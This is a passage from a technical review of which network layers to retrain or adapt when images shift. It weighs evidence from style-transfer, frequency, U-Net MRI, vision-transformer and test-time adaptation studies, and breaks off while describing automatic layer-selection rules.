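Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape-based choices but lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had a fairly weak shape bias. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape-based choices and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04, so shape bias explains essentially none of the differences in accuracy.

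Adding styles to the edge maps raised accuracy by almost ten points, which suggests that variety of style is what helps. The comparison between edge maps and stylised photographs is less fair. In the second stage of training, Mummadi and colleagues gave stylised photographs full weight but gave edge maps, plain or stylised, only a hundredth of the photographs' weight, because a higher weight reduced accuracy on clean images.

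Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as a strong form of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to give the network more variety.

This is compatible with the claim that corruption resembles a change of style, but the claim need not be true to explain it. A network trained on many versions of each texture may learn to rely on several cues, so it can still use one when a corruption removes another.

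A second experiment is closer to adaptation. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scales and shifts of its normalisation layers on one corruption at a time. Accuracy on that corruption, averaged over severities, rose from 43.0% to 77.3% for Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% for speckle noise. For pixelation it rose from 78.5% to 87.0%, about the same as on clean images.

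The network's filters stayed fixed, so they must already have produced features that survive these corruptions. New scales can strengthen those features and weaken the ones that have become unreliable. This fits the idea that channel scales matter, but reweighting features is different from restoring the statistics of a clean image. Mummadi and colleagues retrained the normalisation parameters throughout the network, so the result doesn't show at which depth the retraining mattered.

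Siedel and colleagues give the best comparison of style with other ways of varying the training images. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-4 with and without AdaIN style transfer, and with and without TrivialAugment, a method that applies randomly chosen geometric or colour changes. They also added synthetic images from a generative model in some runs. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

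| Added in training | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| Both, with synthetic images | 71.6 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, style transfer alone gains 13.4 points and TrivialAugment alone gains 17.0. Together they gain 21.3, about four points more than TrivialAugment alone but much less than the sum of the two, so their benefits must partly overlap. If corruption were mainly a change of style, style transfer should be the stronger of the two. However, some of TrivialAugment's colour changes could also count as changes of style.

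Siedel and colleagues suggest that stylisation helps because it makes the network learn shapes instead of textures. The results of Mummadi and colleagues are a good reason to doubt this explanation.

### Swapping channel statistics between images

Style transfer changes the training images. In 2021, Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, in *Permuted AdaIN*, made the change inside the network, which allowed them to compare blocks. During training only, their method randomly pairs each image in a batch with another and uses AdaIN to replace its channel statistics with the other's. Like MixStyle, it is meant to make the network rely less on these statistics, but it swaps them completely instead of blending them.

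The swap happens after a convolution and before batch normalisation. Normalisation doesn't undo it, because exchanging means and variances among the images of a batch leaves the mean and variance of the whole batch unchanged. The swap happens at each convolutional layer with a probability of 1%, so in a ResNet-18 with about 20 convolutions, at least one swap happens in roughly one training step out of six.

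This small change lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.8 and its error on clean images from 22.9% to 22.3%. So relying less on channel statistics makes a network more robust on ImageNet-C, as the style explanation predicts.

The evidence from CIFAR-100-C is weaker. Nuriel and colleagues added the swaps to two networks already trained with AugMix, another augmentation method. A ResNeXt-29's average error on corrupted images fell from 34.4% to 31.6%, but its error on clean images fell more, from 21.0% to 17.3%. A DenseNet also improved more on clean images. The swaps seem to have made these networks better classifiers in general rather than more resistant to corruption.

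Nuriel and colleagues say their method helps least against noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which preserve global statistics, and helps more against weather and contrast changes. This pattern would support the style explanation if it held consistently. It holds for the ResNeXt, where the average gain is about 5 points for weather and contrast and less than 2 for the other corruptions.

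The ResNet-50 does not show this pattern on ImageNet-C. Its largest gain by far is on pixelation, where the corruption error fell from 77 to 66. Fog and brightness, which should have gained most, improved by only 2 points each. The average gain is 3.6 points for weather and contrast and 4.3 points for the corruptions that should have gained least.

Nuriel and colleagues applied the swaps to blocks at different depths of a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images.

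| Blocks with swaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 1 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 76.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 76.4 |
| 4 | 77.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 78.1 |
| All | 77.8 |

Swaps in the first two blocks made almost no difference, and nearly all the benefit came from the last two. So the channel statistics that mislead the network most on clean images are in the late blocks. If the misleading information were style, and style were stored early, we would expect the opposite. But the table covers only clean images, and Nuriel and colleagues don't report the same comparison on corrupted images, which would test the style explanation directly.

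The result also limits the class-information explanation, because it suggests that changing late statistics does not always do harm. Swapping them in block 4 did not lower accuracy, although mixing them after block 4 did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The difference probably comes from how often and where the statistics were changed. Zhou and colleagues mixed them half the time, right before the classifier. *Permuted AdaIN* swaps them rarely, and in an ordinary ResNet unit a swap alters only the correction F(x), while the unit's input x passes on unchanged. More frequent swaps did lower accuracy, to well below 75% at probabilities above 10%.

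Nuriel and colleagues also replaced an image's statistics with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, which they attribute to statistics that natural images never produce. If they drew the standard deviations in the same way, about half would have been negative, which would have inverted the affected channels. Mummadi and colleagues used random statistics without such a large drop in accuracy, but they drew the standard deviations from the range 0.1 to 1.

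"Style" is also a doubtful name for what these statistics contain. Nuriel and colleagues swapped them between two images in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The output took on the colours and general appearance of the second image but kept the fine detail of the first. The original style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues changed the fine detail too, giving a cat elephant skin. Means and variances therefore seem to capture lighting and colour better than texture, at least in this demonstration.

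### Early layers in networks that don't adapt

If corruption does much of its harm through the early layers, a network whose early layers react less to it should be more robust without any adaptation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They compared a ResNet-18's features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the opening layers and block 1, the two sets of features became less similar as training went on, especially for severe corruptions. In deeper blocks, the similarity fluctuated without a clear trend.

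They then tried two ways to preserve the early layers as they were early in training. One freezes these layers after a few passes through the training data and continues training the rest. The other trains the whole network, later resets the early layers to a saved earlier version, and then changes them only slowly. A normally trained ResNet-50 was 39.2% accurate on ImageNet-C. Freezing raised this to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%.

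Freezing usually lowers accuracy on clean images. When combined with CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others, freezing lowered clean accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Most of the other combinations also lost about two points.

Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points, from the start of training to the 40th pass through the data, and robustness declined slightly the later they froze. Freezing at the start leaves the early layers with their random initial weights, and even this beat normal training. This makes the paper's title questionable, because robustness may not "emerge" in early training. Random filters may already be less sensitive to corruption than trained ones, which learn to respond to fine detail because it helps on clean images.

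This supports a role for early layers in letting corruption through, but it doesn't show that the cause is the style they hold, or that they are the only place to fix the problem. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features at different depths of a ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each lost on corrupted images. Three established training methods, including AugMix, greatly reduced this loss in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the shallow ones. Later layers can evidently learn to cope with disturbed early features if training gives them enough variety.

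Robust early layers add little to test-time adaptation. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 37.4% when Tent started from a network with early-frozen layers and 37.9% when it started from one with reverted layers. These gains are much smaller than the three to four points without adaptation, although that comparison mixes severities. Tent probably already corrects much of the same disturbance in the early layers when it re-estimates the BN statistics.

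Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, tested the later layers. They kept the early layers of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 fixed, gave the later layers new random weights and retrained those on clean images. The error on corrupted images is an average over all 75 conditions.

| Layers kept | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
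| Whole network | 8.0 | 31.6 |
| First block | 8.8 | 32.6 |
| First two blocks | 8.5 | 32.9 |

The loss under corruption is about one percentage point, which Ruan and colleagues describe as 3–4% because they measure it relative to the original error. Much of it accompanies a similar loss on clean images. They take it as evidence that the joint development of early and late layers contributes to robustness, but establishing such a small effect would require repeated runs.

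Replacing the late layers had little effect, but this also doesn't show that robustness is located in the early layers. The new late layers learned from the same images as the old ones, so they could have learned the same things. Ruan and colleagues would have needed to compare this result with the effect of replacing the early layers and keeping the late ones, which they didn't test.

Another of their experiments helps explain why changing early layers is relatively safe. They joined early layers saved at one point in training to late layers saved at another. For versions from passes 200 to 300, the combined networks nearly always made the same predictions as the final network, even on severely corrupted images. The predictions weren't necessarily correct, but the late layers could evidently handle moderate changes in their input. This fits an explanation based on stability that doesn't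 involve style.

### Sorting corruptions by spatial frequency

Spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image, is a more measurable way to describe corruptions than style. Gradual shading has a low frequency, while edges and fine texture have a high one. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) sort ImageNet-C's corruptions by the frequencies they change. Their examples are fog for low frequencies, Gaussian blur for high frequencies and elastic distortion for a mixture. The division isn't strict, since fog also changes high frequencies somewhat.

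In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. The networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mostly carry shading and camera effects. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur made little difference. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

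Frequency explains the different effects of fog and blur better than style does. Both corruptions change how a picture looks without changing what it shows, so calling them changes of style gives no reason to expect such different effects, but knowing which frequencies the network uses does. Fog did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where the network used a wider range of frequencies, so the harm a corruption does depends on the network as well as on the corruption.

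The two descriptions are closely related in the first layer. For a single input map x with M positions and a filter k, ignoring the edges of the image, the variance of the resulting channel before any ReLU is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{f\neq 0}|K(f)|^2\,|X(f)|^2$$

Here |X(f)| is the strength of frequency f in the image, and |K(f)| is how strongly the filter responds to it. The mean depends only on the image's average brightness. First-layer channel statistics therefore roughly summarize how much of each frequency an image contains, but not where anything is.

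Different corruptions affect these statistics differently. Blur multiplies the high frequencies by a factor below 1, while noise adds strength across the frequencies. Moving things around in the image changes the statistics little. For example, the four-pixel rows (0, 0, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have mean 1 and variance 3.

Elastic distortion mostly moves parts of an image around, so it should barely affect first-layer statistics. It is also hard to call a change of style, because it changes the arrangement of objects, which Gatys and colleagues treated as content. Re-estimating statistics barely helped a ResNet-20 with elastic distortion, as one would expect, but it helped a ResNet-50 a lot on ImageNet pictures. Neither style nor first-layer frequencies explain that large gain well.

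Pixelation is a less clear case because it gives every picture the same blocky texture, which could be called a style, but also permanently removes detail. Widening the definition of style to cover any change that leaves the label alone would make every corruption a change of style, and the hypothesis would no longer predict which corruptions early layers can repair.

Frequency doesn't explain which layers need adapting either. Şirin and colleagues trained each network from scratch and adapted none of its layers. Their categories also don't match Kaplun and colleagues' results for retraining block 1. JPEG compression, pixelation, noise and glass blur all strongly affect fine detail, yet retraining block 1 beat full retraining by the most on JPEG compression and pixelation and trailed it by the most on glass blur and Gaussian noise.

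Whether a corruption is random separates these cases better than style or frequency does. Unlike noise and glass blur, which are random, JPEG compression and pixelation always turn the same clean image into the same corrupted one, so an early block can learn to compensate where enough information survives. This favours the entry-point explanation, but undoing a fault where it enters works only if the fault is regular enough to learn.

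## Does the early-layer result hold in other architectures?

The early-layer result holds only partly in other architectures. U-Nets, convolutional networks for outlining organs in medical scans, also adapt to a new scanner better through their early layers than their late ones. In vision transformers, the best layers to adapt vary: the first layer for tissue slides from a new hospital, the last blocks for satellite images of a new region, and blocks near the middle for corrupted images without labels. Most of these experiments also differ from the ResNet ones in the kind of shift, the loss or the type of parameter trained, so architecture is seldom the only possible reason for a different result.

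### What changes in a transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches. A layer called the patch embedding then applies the same linear map to every patch, turning each into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, the base-sized model with 16×16-pixel patches, turns a 224×224-pixel image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Twelve blocks of the same design then process the tokens. Each block contains a self-attention layer, which mixes the tokens, and a small fully connected network (MLP), which works on each token separately.

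Self-attention replaces token x_i with a weighted sum over all the tokens:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here V is a learned matrix, and q_i and k_j are vectors of length d, computed from tokens i and j by learned linear functions. The weight a_ij is large when q_i and k_j match, however far apart the two patches are. The first transformer block can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image, whereas each output of block 1 in a ResNet-50 depends on only 35 × 35 pixels. So an early transformer block could in principle use distant context to tell noise from detail.

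The patch embedding is more limited. It can exactly undo a linear colour change that is the same for every pixel, but it can't fully undo a blur, because blurring mixes pixels near a patch's edge with pixels in the next patch, and the patches don't overlap.

Transformers usually standardise their features with layer normalisation, which takes the mean and variance over the features of a single token:

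$$y_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

The network stores no normalization statistics from training, so there are none to re-estimate, and re-estimation accounts for most of the label-free improvement in BN networks. The normalization layers can be adapted only by changing their scales γ and shifts β.

Layer normalisation corrects some corruptions by itself. If every feature of a token doubles, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the output stays the same. But it can't remove a change in one feature alone. Suppose a token is (1, −1, 1, −1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a corruption adds 4 to the first feature in every image. The new token (5, −1, 1, −1) has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.45, so normalisation gives (1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82). The first feature is still too high, and the third has fallen from 1 to 0 although the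 corruption didn't change it. BN re-estimation would remove the added 4 completely.

Layer normalisation makes a network less dependent on batch size. Niu and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy dropped severely in a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation when batches had fewer than eight images, but changed much less in a ViT, which uses layer normalisation.

Transformers also make it easier to compare depths fairly. A ResNet's blocks differ in size, but those of a ViT-B/16 all have about 7 million weights each, so if one adapts better than another, size can't be the reason.

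### U-Nets and medical scans

A U-Net has an encoder (the contracting path), which shrinks the feature maps as a classifier does, and a decoder (the expanding path), which enlarges them again so that the network can label every pixel. Skip connections carry the maps from each level of the encoder directly to the same level of the decoder.

A U-Net's first layers are close to both the input and the output, because skip connections carry their feature maps directly to the last layers. If a new scanner disturbs these maps, the last layers receive both the disturbed maps and the deeper features computed from them. Retraining the first layers can correct both, but retraining the last layers can't repair the deeper features.

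Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020), in *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, tested this on 359 MRI scans of the head. The scans come from six types of scanner (three manufacturers, each with two magnetic field strengths), which gives 30 pairs of source and target. The network had to separate the brain from the rest of the head. The score was the surface Dice, which compares the predicted outline A with the correct outline B:

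$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Parts of the two outlines count as matching if they lie within 1 mm of each other, and a perfect outline scores 1.

Networks scored 0.85 to 0.89 on scans from their own type of scanner. On other scanners the loss ranged from almost nothing (0.87 instead of 0.89) to nearly everything (0.09 instead of 0.87). To compare such different pairs, Shirokikh and colleagues measured the share of the loss that retraining recovered:

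$$D_R=\frac{D-D_B}{D_O-D_B}$$

D is the score after retraining, D_B is the score before it, and D_O is the score of a network trained on the target scanner. In the worst pair, a retrained network that scored 0.48 would have recovered (0.48 − 0.09)/(0.87 − 0.09), or half, of the gap between D_B and D_O.

The study compared retraining the first three convolutional layers, the last three, and the whole network. The first three and last three layers have the same number of weights, so comparing them avoids the difference in size that complicates most of the ResNet results. The labelled data ranged from three whole scans down to 1/48 of the slices in one scan, or about six slices. Retraining the first three layers beat retraining the last three in almost every set-up, but beat retraining the whole network only when labels were very scarce. The pattern was the same in a U-Net without residual units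 and when training used rotated and flipped images.

This is good evidence that adapting early layers works better than adapting late ones when the scanner changes. But it doesn't cover the middle layers, and all three strategies used the same learning rates, which may have suited some better than others.

The same group examined the middle a year later. Zakazov, Shirokikh and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation*, let the network learn which blocks to retrain. Their method, SpotTUnet, keeps a frozen copy F and a trainable copy F̃ of every block. For each image, a second network picks one copy of block l by setting I_l to 1 (frozen) or 0 (retrained):

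$$x_l=I_l\,F_l(x_{l-1})+(1-I_l)\,\tilde F_l(x_{l-1})$$

The loss adds a penalty λ for every retrained block. Zakazov and colleagues chose λ on five pairs of scanners and tested on the other 25, with 8 to 800 labelled slices. With 800 slices, the best λ was close to zero. With fewer slices, a positive penalty improved the score, so retraining fewer blocks helped.

SpotTUnet mostly retrained encoder blocks, especially with little data, which supports the earlier preference for adapting layers near the input. But it did not preferentially retrain the very first layers, where the feature maps have full resolution. Zakazov and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2020 conclusion.

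The 2020 experiment never tested those later encoder blocks, so the contradiction is weaker than it sounds. The penalty also counts every block equally, however many weights it has. In a standard U-Net, blocks have more channels as the maps shrink, so SpotTUnet can make a larger correction for the same penalty by choosing a block nearer the bottleneck. SpotTUnet was only as accurate as the better of retraining the first layers and retraining everything, so its choices weren't clearly better than these simpler ones.

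They also tested histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values of a target scan to follow the source distribution. It lowered the average score from 0.55 with no adaptation to 0.29. If scanners differ mainly in brightness and contrast, which is the usual explanation for the shift, matching should have helped a good deal. Matching can distort a scan when the proportions of brain and background differ, so this result doesn't rule out the brightness explanation, but it does show that correcting the overall distribution of pixel values isn't enough.

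*Fine tuning U-Net for ultrasound image segmentation* (Amiri, Brooks and Rivaz, 2020) studied a larger shift. A U-Net without batch normalisation was trained to outline objects in 10,000 photographs. Either its first half (the contracting path) or its second half (the expanding path) was then retrained to outline tumours and other lesions in 163 breast ultrasound images. Performance was measured with the ordinary Dice score, which compares areas instead of outlines. Retraining the contracting path gave a score of 0.80, while retraining the expanding path gave 0.72, although the expanding path has about twice as many weights. The scores varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between test folds, so the gap is probably real.

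Amiri and colleagues suggest that the early layers have to learn about speckle, the grainy pattern that scattered sound waves produce. However, the U-Net's contracting path is half the network and includes its deepest layers. They also unfroze the network block by block, and starting from the first block worked better than starting from the last. They note that "shallow" and "deep" are ambiguous in a U-Net because each layer has both short and long routes to the input, so they measure depth by the longest route.

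On chest X-rays, retraining either half of the network gave a score of 0.98. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the different character of the images, but two choices can't differ much on a task where both are almost perfect. Even for ultrasound, the encoder isn't always the preferred part to retrain. *Segmenting Fetal Head with Efficient Fine-tuning Strategies in Low-resource Settings* (2024) proposes retraining the decoder to outline fetal heads.

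### Retraining a transformer with labels

Lee and colleagues compared retraining different parts of a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web. They used two datasets on which they also compared optimisers. In Camelyon17, the network detects tumours in tissue slides. In FMoW, it identifies 62 types of building or land use in satellite images. The FMoW target images show Africa, and they retrained on one image per class. The table gives the accuracy from retraining each part.

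| Part retrained | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| All layers | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Patch embedding | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

The same architecture needs adapting at opposite ends for different shifts. Adapting the patch embedding works best on Camelyon17, and adapting the last three blocks works best on FMoW, with either optimiser. Lee and colleagues explain that the hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly in lighting, while the regions in FMoW differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. A change of lighting or stain alters the colours throughout a slide, which is close to the kind of change that a new linear embedding can undo exactly.

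But on Camelyon17, only retraining the embedding helps consistently, and its advantage with AdamW is small. With SGD, retraining the first three blocks is no better than retraining everything, and with AdamW it is worse than not retraining at all, so the table doesn't show that early layers in general are best. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks is best by a larger margin, though the accuracies vary by 2 to 3 points between runs.

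Lee and colleagues also retrained the CLIP transformer on Living-17, one of their two subgroup shifts, after dividing it into four groups of blocks. Retraining only the third group gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the first group, 82.9% for the fourth and 77.3% for all layers. A middle block was also best in their ResNet-50, but by only 0.4 points, so on this shift the transformer gives much stronger evidence for retraining middle layers. The two networks had different pretraining, which may explain some of the difference in margin.

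The results on these three data sets support the claim that the best layers to adapt depend on the shift. None of the data sets contains artificial corruptions, so the results can't show whether early layers of a transformer are the best ones to adapt for blur or noise.

### Adapting a transformer without labels

The experiments on corrupted images mostly use no labels, so stability becomes a problem. Lee and colleagues' continuous MEMO runs on ImageNet-C used a transformer, and the results also bear on the style explanation. Updating only the first block raised accuracy most on elastic distortion (from 35.0% to 40.5%) and glass blur (from 19.4% to 24.8%), and added less than one point on brightness, contrast and fog. If early layers helped by correcting style, the pattern should be roughly the reverse. Accuracy on brightness was already 74%, which left little room for improvement, but contrast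 and fog had plenty.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, compared different parts of a CLIP transformer on CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity. Their method tries to push the classes apart. It averages the final features of all images that the network assigns to class c, which gives z_c, and increases the distance of these averages from the overall average z:

$$\mathcal V=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert z_c-z\rVert^2$$

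Earlier work found that corruption makes the final features of all images more alike. On CIFAR-100-C, the spread between the features of the true classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98 across corruptions and severities.

| Part of the ViT-B/32 updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 63.6 |
| Last block | 63.4 |
| Last MLP | 62.9 |
| All layer-normalisation parameters | 71.0 |

The original CLIP was 59.0% accurate. Bao and colleagues give the network seven different phrases describing each class, which alone raises accuracy to 61.4%. Updating the embedding or the last block adds only about two points to that.

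Adapting the first part of the network works as well here as adapting the last. This may be partly because Mint restores the original weights after every batch and carries over only running averages, which prevents harmful changes from building up in late layers. Lee and colleagues likewise found that early layers lost their advantage under MEMO when the network was reset after each image.

The 71.0% for layer normalisation is weak evidence about depth, because those parameters occur in every block. It also may not show that they are the best type of parameter to adapt. Bao and colleagues list a single learning rate for this network, 0.007, and the Adam optimiser restarts with every batch, so its one step moves each parameter by about 0.007. That change is small for a normalisation scale, which is usually near 1, but large for an ordinary weight, which is usually far smaller.

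Their theory also points to the output end of the network. In a simplified model with two classes, the spread between classes is

$$\mathcal V=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_{\text{noise}}\right)}$$

where μ is the part of the features that distinguishes the classes, d_irr counts the irrelevant features, s is the severity, δ is the shift common to all corrupted images, and d_noise counts the noisy features. If the first two terms are 4 each and the bracket is 8, the spread falls from 0.5 on clean images to 0.25 at s = 1. Bao and colleagues prove that one step on the normalisation scales reduces the weight of the shifted features and, if the predictions are good enough, raises the weight of the useful ones. But the proof concerns one normalisation layer just before the output. They don't report updating that layer alone, or only the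 early normalisation layers.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, made a cleaner comparison of depths. They updated only layer-normalisation scales and shifts in a ViT-Base, so each block contributes the same number of parameters of the same type. Their loss combines the entropy of the predictions with the distance between source and target statistics in each layer. To save memory, they estimate the gradient by changing the parameters θ in random directions u and comparing the losses:

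$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{L(\theta+cu_i)-L(\theta-cu_i)}{2c}\,u_i$$

Here k is the number of random directions and c is a small step. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with blocks numbered from 1. Zhang and colleagues number them from 0, so their "layer 0" is block 1 here.

| Starting block | That block alone | Three blocks from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
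| 2 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 65.7 |
| 6 | 63.8 | 64.8 |

The unadapted network reached 55.5%, and updating all twelve blocks gave 63.7%. Every choice of blocks in the table improves on no adaptation, but block 1 helps least and makes other choices worse when added to them. Updating blocks 2 to 5 gave 65.6%, and adding block 1 lowered this to 62.9%. The best three blocks were 4 to 6, which end at the middle of the network.

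Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first block holds general features, such as edges, that are better left unchanged. The poor result from updating it is surprising because their loss compares statistics in every layer. Updating a block can change the statistics only of that block and later ones, so this loss should favour early updates.

Their way of estimating the gradient may be part of the reason. A random change to block 1 disturbs all the blocks after it, so the estimate may be noisier there, or the shared learning rate may be too high. The method also works less well as the number of parameters grows, which could explain why three blocks beat twelve but doesn't affect comparisons between different sets of three blocks.

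In the paper's test with ordinary gradients, EATA, an entropy method that skips unreliable images, reached 66.5% when it updated all the normalisation layers but only 59.4% when it updated just those in the last two blocks. Updating only the late layers is therefore a poor choice for this transformer, as it is for most ResNets, but this result doesn't show that the first block is a good choice.

### Where the correct answer appears

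In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) retrained a whole transformer, ViT-B/16, and examined what had changed inside it. They trained on 10,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian blur or noise at one of three severities. Training on the heaviest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy or clean images.

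Gao and colleagues then applied the final classifier to the class token after every block. This extra token collects information from the patches and normally reaches the classifier only after the last block. The retrained and original networks gave the correct class about the same probability in the early blocks. In the middle-to-late blocks, the networks trained on the heaviest corruption gave it a higher probability, so the researchers tentatively suggest that the improvement lies there.

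The measurement can't settle that. The final classifier was trained on the last block's output, so it may not detect an improvement in early features until later blocks have converted them into a form it can use. An improvement in the patch embedding could therefore also show up first in block 8. Since Gao and colleagues retrained every layer, they would have to swap individual blocks between the original and retrained networks to find out which changes matter.

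Linear probes avoid this problem by training a new classifier for each layer while the network stays frozen. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) applied them to a base-sized ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The last layers gave good features for flowers and for clean CIFAR-10 images. The intermediate layers became increasingly useful for images with altered contrast or speckle noise. After the whole network was fine-tuned, accuracy again rose steadily towards the last layers.

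*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) likewise found that, under a strong shift, the best features were inside the MLPs of intermediate blocks. Class information evidently survives to the middle of the network, but the later blocks make it harder to extract. This is a reason to adapt late layers when labels are available. Adapting early layers could also work, since better inputs might let the late blocks function normally without being changed.

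### Convolutional networks without batch normalisation

Comparing blocks in a convolutional network that uses another kind of normalisation would separate the effect of convolution from that of batch normalisation, but there is little evidence of this kind. The ultrasound U-Net of Amiri and colleagues had no batch normalisation, so re-estimated statistics can't explain why its contracting path adapted better.

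The ResNet-26 in Lee and colleagues' MEMO experiment on CIFAR-10-C may be a second network without batch normalisation. *TTAPS* (2022) uses a ResNet-26 to allow comparison with MEMO and related methods, and gives it group normalisation because a single test image provides no meaningful batch statistics. If Lee and colleagues' network had the same design, the 5.7-point advantage of adapting only the first layer over adapting all layers, under continuous updating, doesn't depend on batch normalisation either.

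Most studies of the group-normalised ResNet-50 choose in advance which layers to adapt. *Adapt in the Wild* freezes the last block on the assumption that deep layers are more sensitive, but does not test the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues updated only the normalisation parameters of stage 2 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 31.3% to 44.9%. EATA reached 47.1%, but with a different loss and ordinary gradients. Neither result shows how well adapting another block would have worked under the same conditions.

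ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that uses layer normalisation, would be a useful test. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence. It fine-tuned a pretrained ConvNeXt, two ResNets and four vision transformers, and tested them on five shifts, including Camelyon17 and FMoW. Freezing the first layer raised average accuracy on the shifted images from 72.0% to 76.7% with SGD, but only from 76.0% to 76.5% with AdamW. For the convolutional networks, "first layer" means the opening convolution and the first block.

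In the transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer had much larger gradients than the rest. SGD therefore changes that layer too much, and AdamW's adjusted step sizes help prevent this. The cause appears to be the training method more than the architecture, because when Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet with AdamW instead of SGD, its first layer also had the larger gradients. A difference between an older ResNet and a newer network may therefore come from the pretraining optimiser rather than from attention or normalisation.

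Kumar and colleagues recommend freezing the first layer, while Lee and colleagues get their best Camelyon17 results by training only that layer. These findings don't conflict, because the labelled images come from different hospitals. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on slides from the original hospitals and tested on a new one, so the first layer could not learn the new hospital's colours. Lee and colleagues retrained the layer on slides from the new hospital.

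## Can the right layers be chosen automatically?

Automatic rules usually beat adapting the whole network, but they don't reliably find the best layers. On corrupted images with labels, the best-known rule achieves about half the advantage of adapting the best block. Without labels, much of the benefit seems to come from changing the network less, and some rules do little better than always adapting the first block.

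A rule for choosing layers would be useful because people seldom know in advance what kind of shift they face. In the labelled experiments, the best part to retrain ranged from the first block for corruption to the last layer for renumbered classes. Trying every part of a ResNet-50 takes five training runs, plus extra labelled images to compare the results. Test-time adaptation has no labels, so this comparison is impossible there.

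### Two rules for labelled images

Lee and colleagues tested two rules that need only one training run. Auto-RGN compares the size of a layer's gradient with the size of its weights, a ratio called the relative gradient norm:

$$\text{RGN}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}$$

Here θ is one group of weights, such as a layer's filters, and g is the gradient of the loss for that group. After each pass through the data, Auto-RGN rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each group's learning rate by its ratio. If one layer has gradient norm 0.2 and weight norm 10, and another has gradient norm 0.1 and weight norm 1, their ratios are 0.02 and 0.1. The second layer gets a higher learning rate although its gradient is smaller. The reasoning is that layers with relatively large gradients may carry more information about the target task.

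Auto-SNR uses the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which measures how well different images agree on the direction of change. If g_ij is the gradient of weight j on image i, the ratio for that weight is

$$\text{SNR}_j=\frac{(\text{mean of }g_{ij}\text{ over images})^2}{\text{variance of }g_{ij}\text{ over images}}$$

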